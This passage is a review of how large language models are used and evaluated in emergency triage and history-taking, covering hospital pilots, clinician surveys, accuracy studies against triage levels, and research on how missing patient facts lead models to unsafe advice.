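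Some hospitals also let clinicians use an LLM to ask questions about a patient's record. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a hospital-wide assistant, not specific to triage, inside the record system of a European university hospital. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages from patient data, hospital documents and medical literature and gives them to the model before it answers. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or to write and summarise documents. Users sent less feedback once the assistant became routine, so the hospital can't count on them to report omissions.

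A group of primary care clinics in Kenya uses an LLM to comment on clinicians' decisions about current patients, but these clinics are not emergency departments.

### The Hong Kong triage pilot

Tin Shui Wai Hospital began testing iSTriage in its emergency department in October 2024. Mak, Lai and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) and Artificial intelligence for emergency department triage*. Speech recognition turns spoken Cantonese or English into text, and an LLM translates the Chinese into English for the record. When certain keywords or contexts come up, software starts a decision tree based on the local triage guideline. The tree prompts the nurse with follow-up questions and, if it covers the case, gives a triage level.

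Eighteen nurses took part, and the hospital evaluated 100 patients. The system produced follow-up questions for 86% of cases but could assign a triage level in only 36%. Mak and colleagues report 97% accuracy and describe the errors as overtriage, but they don't say how many patients the accuracy figure covers. If it covers only the patients who received a level, about 35 of 36 were correct. Even with no undertriage among 36 patients, the true undertriage rate could plausibly be as high as 8%.

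Speech recognition was about 70% accurate, which the hospital considered too low for routine triage. In a system that relies on keywords, recognition errors can cause an omission before any medical reasoning starts. If the software transcribes "warfarin" incorrectly, a question that depends on that word may never appear. The pilot also found no time saving, partly because nurses had to copy the results into the department's record system by hand. Even so, 78% of the staff surveyed agreed that the tool could improve patient safety.

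Researchers elsewhere have tested LLMs on triage without using them to guide care. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) used recorded conversations in Korea after the patients had been treated. Wong and Wong, who work at two other Hong Kong hospitals, also studied past cases. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) used invented conversations in Saudi Arabia. Such studies can measure accuracy, but they don't show that a hospital has adopted the model.

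### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

The most detailed prospective study of an LLM taking histories from real patients took place outside the emergency department. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a system that Google built on its Gemini models. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients used AMIE before an urgent-care appointment (a prompt appointment for a problem that is not an emergency) at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The clinic's triage staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise someone who did.

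The study also excluded patients with a known pregnancy, a mental health complaint or more than one main complaint. Two people had to leave during the chat because their real concern involved pregnancy or mental health, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit.

Each patient typed answers to AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked about the complaint and medical history, summarised its understanding so that the patient could correct it, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. Throughout the conversation, the system kept a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, which it used to choose further questions. The list of missing information shows what still has to be asked, much as an empty field in a form does. However, the model writes the list, so a risk factor that it does not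 identify will not be on it.

A physician watched every conversation live by screen sharing and could stop it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became distressed or asked to stop. No conversation had to be stopped, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The physicians stepped in to speak to three patients. They checked one patient's symptoms for a possible emergency, told another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. These safety results are for AMIE with a physician watching and may not hold for AMIE alone.

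Other physicians later rated the quality of the conversations for the 98 patients who went on to their appointment. They judged the past medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. AMIE did not cover family history in 43 cases, which the raters considered acceptable. These results are encouraging for patients at low risk. But raters can more easily notice a question AMIE failed to ask than a fact it failed to learn, because a transcript may not show that a patient forgot to mention a medicine.

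AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients, and its first suggestion matched that diagnosis for 55. The researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks later. No diagnostic test had confirmed it in 52 cases, so some of those diagnoses may be wrong.

Raters who did not know which plan came from AMIE found no significant difference in safety between its plans and the clinicians' plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison is not fully independent because the clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the visit, although in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to look at the transcript or summary. The study also had no group of patients who received usual care without AMIE, so it can't show whether the system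 improved patients' health.

Getting clinicians to use a tool may be harder in an emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on.

### Physicians' own chatbots and search tools

Physicians also use LLMs that their hospital has not built into its systems. *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* (Shy, Baloescu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 658 members of the American College of Emergency Physicians and found that 31% used AI tools from outside their institution, such as ChatGPT or software that reads heart tracings. It also found that 22% used AI-assisted clinical decision support and that 15% reported AI for running the department, a category that combines triage with capacity and staffing. Neither figure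 separates LLMs from other kinds of AI. The respondents volunteered and made up only 2% of the membership, so they may be more interested in AI than their colleagues.

Medical Dialogues' *Current Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools by Emergency Physicians* adds that 63% of those who used outside tools used ChatGPT. Medical Dialogues treats the 31% who used outside tools as a share of the physicians who use any AI, which would put ChatGPT users at about 12% of all respondents. If the 31% is instead a share of everyone surveyed, the figure would be about 20%.

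*Real-World Usage and Perceptions of LLMs Among Emergency Physicians* (Okada, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 362 emergency physicians in Japan, conducted between June and August 2025. Of these, 80.1% had used an LLM, and 80% of those users did so at least once a week. The paper gives a figure of 43.1% for clinical decision support, which is about 35% of everyone surveyed if it is a share of users. Younger physicians were more likely to use LLMs for decision support, with the odds falling by about 3% for each additional year of age. Accuracy and reliability were the most common concern in the written comments.

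Some physicians prefer OpenEvidence, an LLM chatbot designed to answer physicians' medical questions. The Miami Herald reports that a third of Mount Sinai's 9,000 doctors were already using it regularly when the health system's executives learned of this in a meeting with the company. OpenEvidence says it received 30 million questions and consultations in one month, but it does not say how many came from emergency physicians.

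In all these cases, the physician decides what to type and whether to follow the answer. The surveys don't record which patient details physicians included, whether the answers changed their decisions, or what happened to the patients.

### Patients who ask a chatbot first

Many more people use consumer chatbots than any of the hospital tools. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026), OpenAI reported that about 200 million of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask a health question each week. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their health records and ask whether they need care. A test on written cases found that it often underestimated emergencies. OpenAI's figures cover health questions of every kind, so they don't show how many people ask from an emergency waiting room.

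Michigan Public (2026) reports that Bethany Crystal, a New York woman, woke from a nap with red spots on her legs. By her account, ChatGPT advised her to get evaluated immediately for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors eventually diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, an autoimmune disorder that can lower platelet counts and increase bleeding. Crystal says she might not have reached the emergency room in time if the chatbot had been less insistent.

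Her case is evidence that a chatbot can prompt someone to seek necessary care, but it doesn't indicate how often this happens. The spots were also a red flag, and patients are more likely to mention red flags than risk factors such as an old clot.

Patients may also have consulted a chatbot before they arrive. St Emlyn's, an emergency medicine blog, warns that they often hide this because they expect disapproval, and suggests asking early and without judgement whether they have looked anything up. The answer may include a symptom or risk factor that the patient typed into the chatbot but has not told the nurse.

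## How accurate the models are on real emergency records

Language models' strongest results on real emergency records are in diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on the notes of 76 emergency patients in Boston. From the triage notes alone, o1 named the correct diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients. Two physicians who read the same notes did so for 55.3% and 50.0%. When models assign urgency levels instead, their agreement with clinicians is usually moderate or worse.

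### Diagnosis from a Boston hospital's notes

The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in more detail. The researchers randomly chose 80 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center during a two-week period and were then admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. Using the notes from three stages of each visit, o1, the older model GPT-4o and two physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses per stage. Two other physicians, who had worked out the final diagnosis from the whole record, graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The final paper covers 76 of the patients.

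| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the two physicians for 42 and 38. With so few patients, o1's true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 77%. The researchers found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission, where o1 was right for only two more patients than the better physician.

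Both physicians were internists. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, in the newsletter youcanknowthings, objects that emergency physicians have much more practice at listing diagnoses from very little information, and that the internists fell behind at the two stages emergency doctors usually handle. The objection is fair, but the notes contained more information by the time of admission, which could have narrowed the gap for any physician. Only a comparison with emergency physicians would settle the question.

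The researchers also did not ask o1 to triage patients by judging how soon each should be seen, and the triage notes it was given already included the urgency level the nurse had assigned. Because doctors had admitted every patient in the sample, the study could not test whether o1 would wrongly recommend sending someone home. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey criticises the press release for describing the task as emergency room decisions. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre on triage, disposition and immediate treatment.

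A correct diagnosis can leave out the fact that determines urgency. The man with the nosebleed has the same diagnosis whether or not he takes warfarin. For the man with chest pain, a list of diagnoses that includes acute coronary syndrome could earn full marks even if o1 didn't take his stent into account. The 67.1% therefore doesn't show how often o1 used a risk factor correctly.

### Must-not-miss diagnoses

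Brodeur and colleagues measured how often a model included must-not-miss diagnoses on written teaching cases, but not on the 76 emergency patients. They gave a slightly earlier model, o1-preview, 18 cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients for training doctors. For each case, they calculated what share of a prepared list of dangerous diagnoses the model named from the first triage information.

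o1-preview named a median of 92% of the dangerous diagnoses, which was not significantly higher than GPT-4, senior physicians or trainees. In about a quarter of the cases, it named 62% or less. A sample of 18 cases is too small to rule out a real advantage, but it gives no good reason to assume one. On the same set of virtual patients, o1-preview received a perfect score for how it presented its reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians. A model can therefore present its reasoning much better than physicians without being demonstrably better at naming the dangerous conditions.

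Two of the other experts quoted by the Science Media Centre disagree about how reassuring the emergency results are. Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh thinks such models are starting to look useful as a second opinion, particularly for avoiding a missed diagnosis. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the paper does not analyse where or for whom o1 fails. Its errors might be spread evenly or concentrated among older patients or those with unusual symptoms. For a clinician worried about omissions, Xing's objection matters more than the size of the average gap.

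In another of the paper's experiments, physicians using GPT-4 scored 41% on treatment decisions, about the same as GPT-4 alone. Because of this result, Xing also suspects that doctors defer to AI, but similar scores are weak evidence, since the physicians could have reached their answers independently.

### Agreement with clinicians on urgency

Four larger or more direct tests compare models with clinicians' judgements of urgency. One is the Greek study by Nedos and colleagues. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a German university hospital. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) covers children in California. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) comes from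 Lille, France.

Three of them report weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The version used here penalizes each error by the square of its size in triage levels, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

| Study | Models | Patients | Reference | Agreement | Pattern of errors |
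|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nedos and colleagues | Seven chatbots from 2025 | 39,375 visits, all ages | ESI level from emergency physicians | Kappa 0.18 to 0.47 | Overtriage on average |
| Benning and colleagues | 16 LLMs | 16,107 adult walk-in visits | ESI level from nurses | Kappa 0.18 to 0.75 | Overconfident and inconsistent |
| Narang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, August 2025 version | 228,104 visits by children | ESI level from clinicians | Sicker child identified in 73% of pairs | Younger children favoured |
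| Lansiaux and colleagues | FlauBERT with XGBoost | 657 adults | Three senior emergency physicians | Kappa 0.80, with severe overfitting | Too few critical cases to judge |

In the Greek study, DeepSeek had the highest kappa, 0.467, and matched the physician's level exactly in 59.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 had almost the same kappa but matched exactly in only 43.6%, probably because more of its errors were small. According to the abstract, Claude Sonnet 4 shared the top position with DeepSeek, but its kappa in the detailed results was 0.402.

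All seven models rated patients as more urgent, on average, than the physicians did. The difference ranged from 0.15 of a level for GPT-5 in its Instant mode to 0.74 for Grok. A model can still undertriage many patients, because overrated patients offset underrated ones in the average.

A model that tends to overtriage may also predict discharge for too many patients. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom physicians admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% of them and correctly predicted discharge for about 76% of the others. Qwen identified about 79% of the admitted patients but correctly predicted discharge for only 57% of those who went home. Claude did badly at choosing patients for the Shock Room, one of the destinations based on severity, and assigned many patients who belonged in such destinations to internal medicine. Nedos and colleagues suggest that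 missing vital signs and other clinical details contributed to such errors.

In the German results, only one set-up reached substantial agreement with nurses (a kappa of 0.747), and its prompt took the model through the triage decision in structured steps. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting appears to matter more than a model's size or design. This is plausible, though better agreement with nurses does not prove that patients would be safer.

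Most models were overconfident when asked how sure they were of their answers. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy ranged from about 10 to 36 percentage points. With a gap of 36 points, a model that reports 90% confidence might be right only 54% of the time. In repeated tests, the output varied substantially in 23% of cases. A nurse could therefore get a different answer for the same patient without any new information, and the model's stated confidence would be a poor indicator of whether that answer was right.

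The models were even worse at choosing between the emergency department and an urgent care practice, with a kappa of 0.30 or less. This kind of error may matter more than being off by one triage level, because it can send a patient away from the emergency department.

### Choosing the sicker of two children

Narang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini two children's notes at a time and asked which child was more urgent. The model was right in 73% of 114,052 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice, but its accuracy depended heavily on how far apart the children's triage levels were.

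| Pair of ESI levels | Sicker child identified |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 61% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1 and 5 | 96% |
| 2 and 3 | 78% |
| 3 and 4 | 65% |

Half of the pairs combined a level 3 child with a level 4 child, and these hard but less dangerous comparisons lowered the overall accuracy. Without them, accuracy was 78%. The 84% accuracy for levels 1 and 3 is still worrying, because in 16% of those pairs the model put a less urgent child ahead of one who needed immediate care.

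Accuracy also depended heavily on age. When an infant was sicker than an adolescent, the model was right 89% of the time, but when the adolescent was sicker, it was right only 52% of the time. Clinicians also tend to overrate young children and underrate older ones, so the reference levels may share this bias. If they do, the study understates how strongly the model favours infants.

The method comes from Williams and colleagues' 2024 study of adults at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). GPT-5-mini did worse with children than an older model did with adults, even though GPT-5-mini was more advanced and had a more elaborate prompt. Results in adults are therefore a poor guide to how a model will triage children.

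The notes came from the clinician who saw the child after triage. Narang and colleagues used only the complaint, history, review of symptoms and triage vital signs, but the clinician may have asked questions that the triage nurse had no time for. The model might therefore get less information at the triage desk.

### Lille and Hong Kong

The Lille study's most successful system matched the expert panel exactly in 90% of cases. This is the best headline figure, but the evidence behind it is among the weakest. Like Mount Sinai's admission tool, the system combines a language model, in this case the French FlauBERT, with XGBoost and doesn't write answers, so we can infer little about chatbots from its results.

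The system also learned its training cases too closely, a problem known as overfitting. Its accuracy was 100% on the 526 patients used for training but only about 50% on the 131 used for validation. The 50% is a better guide to how the system would do with new patients. Combining the two groups gives an overall accuracy of almost exactly 90%, which suggests that the 90% Lansiaux and colleagues report is a combined figure, although they do not describe it as one.

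The sample was also unusual. Fewer than ten volunteer nurses recorded their conversations, and the study included only 0.9% of the department's visits. The recordings probably came from calmer moments, when a triage error is less likely.

A Hong Kong study, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, uses past cases to evaluate MECR-RAG, a method that adds retrieval-augmented generation to reduce invented statements. The study notes that kappa values in earlier work ranged from 0.125 to 0.899, depending on the model, the cases and the method of evaluation, so a single kappa is weak evidence about LLMs in general. Retrieval can supply a rule about blood thinners, but the rule will not help if the patient's record omits warfarin.

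### Which results newer models may have overtaken

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 in December 2024, so o1 was almost 17 months old when Science published the results. Newer models have since replaced o1 and the 2025 models in the Greek and Californian studies. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to match or improve on o1's performance. Current models would therefore probably get higher diagnostic scores, and the Greek ranking of seven chatbots is no longer a useful guide for choosing one.

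Newer models may not be better at triage. GPT-5 Instant was one of the newest models in the Greek study and had the lowest agreement with physicians. GPT-5 in its Thinking mode, which spends longer reasoning, did better on most measures, but its kappa was only 0.258. Someone would have to repeat the tests on the same records to find out whether newer models have solved these problems.

All of these studies gave the model a finished record or transcript, so they did not measure accuracy during an ongoing conversation. A better score on old records would not show that a model can choose what to ask next.

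### Why good overall accuracy can hide rare misses

Overall accuracy depends on which patients are in the test. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy on 50 written cases, 25 of which required immediate emergency evaluation. Sending every patient to the emergency department would have been right in half of those cases. In Lille, four of the 657 patients were at the most urgent level. A system that never assigned that level could have been right for 99.4% of patients while missing all four.

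Four patients are also too few to show that a system is safe. Even if the system had recognised all four, its true miss rate could be as high as about 50%. Only one of the four was in the validation group, so the study cannot show how well the system recognises new critically ill patients.

A study would need about 300 critically ill patients, with none missed, to show with reasonable confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of such patients. In the Californian study, 2.3% of children were at level 1, and at that rate it would take about 13,000 visits to find 300 of them. A study of one risk factor, such as warfarin in patients with a nosebleed, would need far more visits because it needs enough patients with both. Even a data set of 39,375 visits may contain too few.

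The German study excluded patients who came by ambulance, so its results apply only to walk-in patients. Critical illness is probably less common among them, and the dangerous cases may be harder to spot.

### The weakness of triage levels as a reference

Agreement with a nurse measures accuracy only if the nurse was right. In the Kaiser Permanente study, nurses undertriaged about a third of the patients who needed a critical intervention. A model that copied every nurse's decision would agree perfectly with the nurses and undertriage the same patients.

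Because the study scores models on their agreement with nurses, a better model could score lower. Suppose nurses recognise 66 of 100 critically ill patients, and a model recognises the same 66 plus 24 more. The model agrees with the nurses about those 66 and about the 10 whom both miss, so its agreement is 76%. The study would count the other 24 as errors, even though they are the patients the model could help most.

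The problem remains when physicians are used instead of nurses, because the Greek physicians could see the patient and measure anything they needed, while the models had only the text. Some disagreements may therefore be due to information the physicians didn't write down rather than poor judgement by the models.

An expert panel is more careful but still uncertain. In Lille, three senior emergency physicians read the same transcripts and vital signs without seeing the nurse's level. They disagreed about 155 of the 657 patients before discussing them. The nurses scored poorly against the panel's final decisions, yet the paper reports that the nurses and the panel assigned the same number of patients to each level. That would be a surprising coincidence if the two groups disagreed so much, and it is a reason for caution about the claim that the system outperformed nurses.

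Patient outcomes can be used to check the models without relying directly on the triage level. Narang and colleagues looked at which child in a pair was later admitted, stayed longer in intensive care or died within 30 days. The clinicians' ESI levels identified that child at least 91% of the time for each outcome, so the levels contain useful information about how ill children are. GPT-5-mini did at least as well as the levels for intensive care and death, though only 217 pairs involved a death. It did worse for admission, at 85% against 91%. The comparison slightly favours the model, because it read notes written after triage.

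Outcomes are also an imperfect measure of urgency. Admission depends partly on how readily a hospital admits patients, and good early treatment can prevent the outcome that would have shown the patient was in danger.

None of these references reliably reflects a risk factor that nobody recorded. Suppose the triage nurse does not ask the man with the nosebleed about blood thinners and assigns him level 4. The record then omits his warfarin, and the reference level is 4. If a model reads that record and answers "4", the study counts its answer as correct.

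## When the risk factor never reaches the model

A model can use only the facts about a patient that are in its prompt. If nobody asks the man with the nosebleed about blood thinners, his warfarin will not be in the prompt. Even if someone knows he takes it, a transcript, summary or record search may leave it out. Either way, the model may give an answer that fits the prompt but is wrong for the patient.

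### A headache and a question nobody asked

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, illustrate the problem with an invented patient. A 41-year-old woman tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, or that it is the worst of her life, and the tool doesn't ask. It suggests a tension headache or migraine, recommends routine follow-up, and advises against a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spine to check for signs of bleeding.

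Pain that peaks within seconds is a red flag, but Sivanathan and colleagues argue that patients often don't volunteer this detail. They may be even more likely to leave out a risk factor such as a blood thinner or an earlier clot.

Sivanathan and colleagues propose tests that deliberately withhold facts, and they also offer an explanation. A model first learns to predict likely text, then to give answers that people like. Neither stage teaches it that missing a haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, or that an unasked question matters. A clinician with a sparse history should consider more diagnoses, investigate sooner and ask for what is missing. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Even if it is right, models can still ask questions, since they do so when their designers tell them to.

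### A thousand headache histories with facts removed

In the preprint *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) measured how models respond as a patient's history becomes less complete. They generated 1,000 conversations between a doctor and a patient with headache or facial pain, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses. Software first set the facts of each case to meet the diagnostic criteria. A small LLM then played the patient, who might be terse, rambling, stoic or vague about dates. The doctor followed a script that covered all 40 features of the headache in a complete history and only 20% of them, or roughly eight, in the sparsest.

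GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and answered seven separate questions about each one. When asked about a CT scan, an MRI scan or a lumbar puncture, they could answer yes, no, or that it was inappropriate to decide from the current information. The last answer is a form of deferral, which means putting off a decision until more information arrives or a human takes over.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, complete history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, complete history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
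|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred on a scan or lumbar puncture | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Gave an emergency routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |

GPT-5.2 still gave a definite answer about 86% of the time when four-fifths of the history was missing. That isn't always a mistake, because "yes, do the scan" can be a cautious response to a sparse history. The triage result in the second row is stronger evidence of danger. It covers seven conditions that threaten life or sight, including subarachnoid haemorrhage and meningitis. Auger and Scott counted an answer as unsafe if the model advised follow-up in one to six months or no follow-up. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers for 3 of 43 patients with complete histories and 18 of 42 with the sparsest ones.

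This seems to have happened because both models fell back on common diagnoses when they had little information. They correctly identified every case of ordinary migraine and tension headache, however sparse the history. For subarachnoid haemorrhage and meningitis, they were right in no more than half of the cases with the sparsest histories. Favouring common diagnoses helps in guessing what a patient most probably has, but it is a poor way to decide who needs to be seen first.

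Missing facts also led to unsafe treatment recommendations. When histories were at most 40% complete, GPT-5-mini recommended indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug that can worsen bleeding, in a third of the haemorrhage cases, while GPT-5.2 never did. However, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe triage advice to 23.5% of the women with emergencies and 7.3% of the men, although these groups were fairly small.

One of the preprint's most alarming figures comes from very few patients. According to the abstract, both models advised against 100% of lumbar punctures for subarachnoid haemorrhage when the transcripts were incomplete. Across all levels of completeness, GPT-5.2 advised against the procedure in 12.5% of the cases that needed it and GPT-5-mini in 18.8%, which fits 2 and 3 patients out of 16. If the patients with sparse histories are among those cases, the 100% covers at most two patients for GPT-5.2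 and three for GPT-5-mini.

The need for the lumbar puncture depends on whether 12 hours have passed since the bleed. When the transcript did not include the time of onset, the models still answered yes or no instead of deferring.

A fuller history would not have prevented every error. Both models were good at diagnosing idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that can cause blindness. But neither ever recommended a lumbar puncture for patients who showed signs of this pressure, although the procedure confirms the diagnosis and relieves the pressure.

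Several features of the design make the results hard to apply to a real department. The models could not ask questions or defer the triage decision. Every transcript ended by stating that the patient's neurological examination was normal. As other facts were removed, this reassuring statement made up more of the remaining evidence, so it may have contributed to the unsafe advice. The models became less safe as facts were removed. Auger and Scott say that clinicians become more cautious when information is scarce, but no clinicians read these transcripts, so the study does not show that doctors would have done better.

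### What people leave out when they describe a case

In Auger and Scott's study, the researchers decided which facts to remove. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, let ordinary people decide what to tell the model. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, read scenarios about a sick person at home and answered two questions: what kind of care the person needed, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. They were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

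When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

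Users' omissions can explain only part of the fall from 94.9% to 34.5%. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, or about 69% on average, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost between the full scenario and the models' replies. At least another 34 were lost between those replies and the users' final answers, because people did not pick up the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct.

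Incomplete descriptions were still common. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, the model had only the partial description. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately withheld a fact to test the model's suggestions.

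Even similar descriptions could lead to different advice. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in nearly the same words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The participants were not ill, and they had just read a scenario that contained all the facts. Real patients may leave out more because they are frightened or have forgotten something, or less because they know their own bodies. A triage nurse would probably pass on more of the important facts than a member of the public, but has little time to collect them. The data are from August to October 2024, so the models are old. Newer ones may ask more questions, though Bean and colleagues doubt that higher test scores alone would help real users.

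They also repeated the experiment with an LLM in place of each participant. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and the simulated users' scores on a scenario did not predict how well people did on it. This is a reason for caution about any study that uses software to play the patient. It matters less for Auger and Scott's main finding, because they chose the missing facts themselves rather than relying on the simulated patient to forget them.

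### Whether more questions help

The obvious remedy is to have the model ask questions. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested this by turning medical exam questions into conversations. One model acts as the doctor and starts with only the patient's age, gender and chief complaint. Another plays the patient and answers from the full record. At each turn, the doctor model either asks a question or chooses one of the exam's answer options.

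The models never asked questions unless the prompt gave them the option. When it did, their accuracy was 11.3% lower than when they answered immediately from the same limited information. Li and colleagues say a key difficulty is deciding when to ask and when to answer. Results improved when the researchers removed irrelevant material and reformatted the conversation, which suggests that badly chosen questions clutter the prompt and make the useful facts harder to find.

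They then added a separate check before each answer, in which the model rated its confidence and asked another question if the rating was too low. Accuracy improved by 22.3% with techniques such as having the model write out its reasons first and averaging several ratings, but it remained 10.3% below the result with the full record.

This approach depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the German study of walk-in patients, most models' stated confidence was well above their accuracy. The exam format also makes the task easier than triage, because the model can use the list of possible answers to decide what to ask about. The models in this test, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old.

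A later project, *ALFA* (2025), trains models to write better clinical questions and tests them in the same simulated conversations. One fixed model decides when to stop asking and chooses the final answer, so only the model that writes the questions changes. This separates question quality from the skill of knowing when to ask.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested questioning on people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a Google chatbot.

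| Version | Who leads the conversation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The user | None required |
| Fixed | The chatbot | A standard medical list, asked in full |
| Flexible | The chatbot | The same list, with irrelevant questions left out |
| Dynamic, live | The chatbot | Its own choice, with possible diagnoses after every turn |
| Dynamic, final | The chatbot | Its own choice, with diagnoses only at the end |

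The researchers checked whether the chatbot's five leading diagnoses included the one the user had received from a healthcare provider. The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.57% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. Accuracy was 77.5% for the two versions with standard questions and 72.1% for the two that chose their own, but this difference was not statistically significant. Interviewing the user therefore seems to matter more than who writes the questions.

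This is the best evidence here that questioning helps, but it comes from a small share of the 13,917 users. Only 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and clinicians reviewed 517 of those cases. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which built the system. The study also measured diagnosis rather than urgency, mostly in people with everyday illnesses.

The standard questions include when the symptom began, where it is, how severe it is and what makes it better or worse. They would probably have revealed that the woman's headache began suddenly. They are less likely to reveal warfarin use or an earlier clot, because they are about the present complaint and not the patient's history. A longer interview can still miss a risk factor if none of its questions is about risk factors.

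Breda and colleagues also asked clinicians to suggest diagnoses from the same conversations. When the clinicians were unsure of their own suggestions, the chatbot's were significantly more accurate. They see this as a sign that the system copes well with limited information. This finding is consistent with Auger and Scott's results. Guessing a common illness from sparse information usually works when most people have common illnesses, but it works badly in a test where a fifth of the diagnoses are emergencies.

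Choosing questions well is also hard. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that asking the single most informative question at each step can be a poor strategy when no question is decisive by itself. The HEART score gives an example. Suppose a man with chest pain has a total of 3 and his only known risk factor is smoking. One or two risk factors score the same, so learning that he has either diabetes or high blood pressure alone would not change his total. But if he has both, his three risk factors raise the total to 4, and he is no longer in the low-risk group. A tool that asks a question only if the answer alone could change the decision would not ask about either condition.

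### Clinicians also leave questions out

A model that fails to ask should be compared with the people who would otherwise ask. Zhou, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM to identify missed information in patient-physician communication*, analysed recordings of 98 visits for the common cold at two US primary care clinics. Physicians did not ask about daily habits such as smoking or drinking in 19% of the visits, and did not ask about medical history in 3%.

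These figures probably make the physicians look more thorough than they are. The physicians were being filmed, only five took part, and a single person judged what each had missed. "Medical history" included symptoms and allergies, so a physician could apparently meet the standard without asking about blood thinners. The omissions also had no visible effect, because every patient had a cold and every diagnosis was correct.

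A triage nurse usually has less time than a physician in a clinic and can ask only a few questions about a patient's history. Kaiser Permanente patients on insulin or a sulfonylurea had a higher risk of undertriage. Nurses may not have learned about the medicine, or they may have known and given it too little weight, and the records do not show which.

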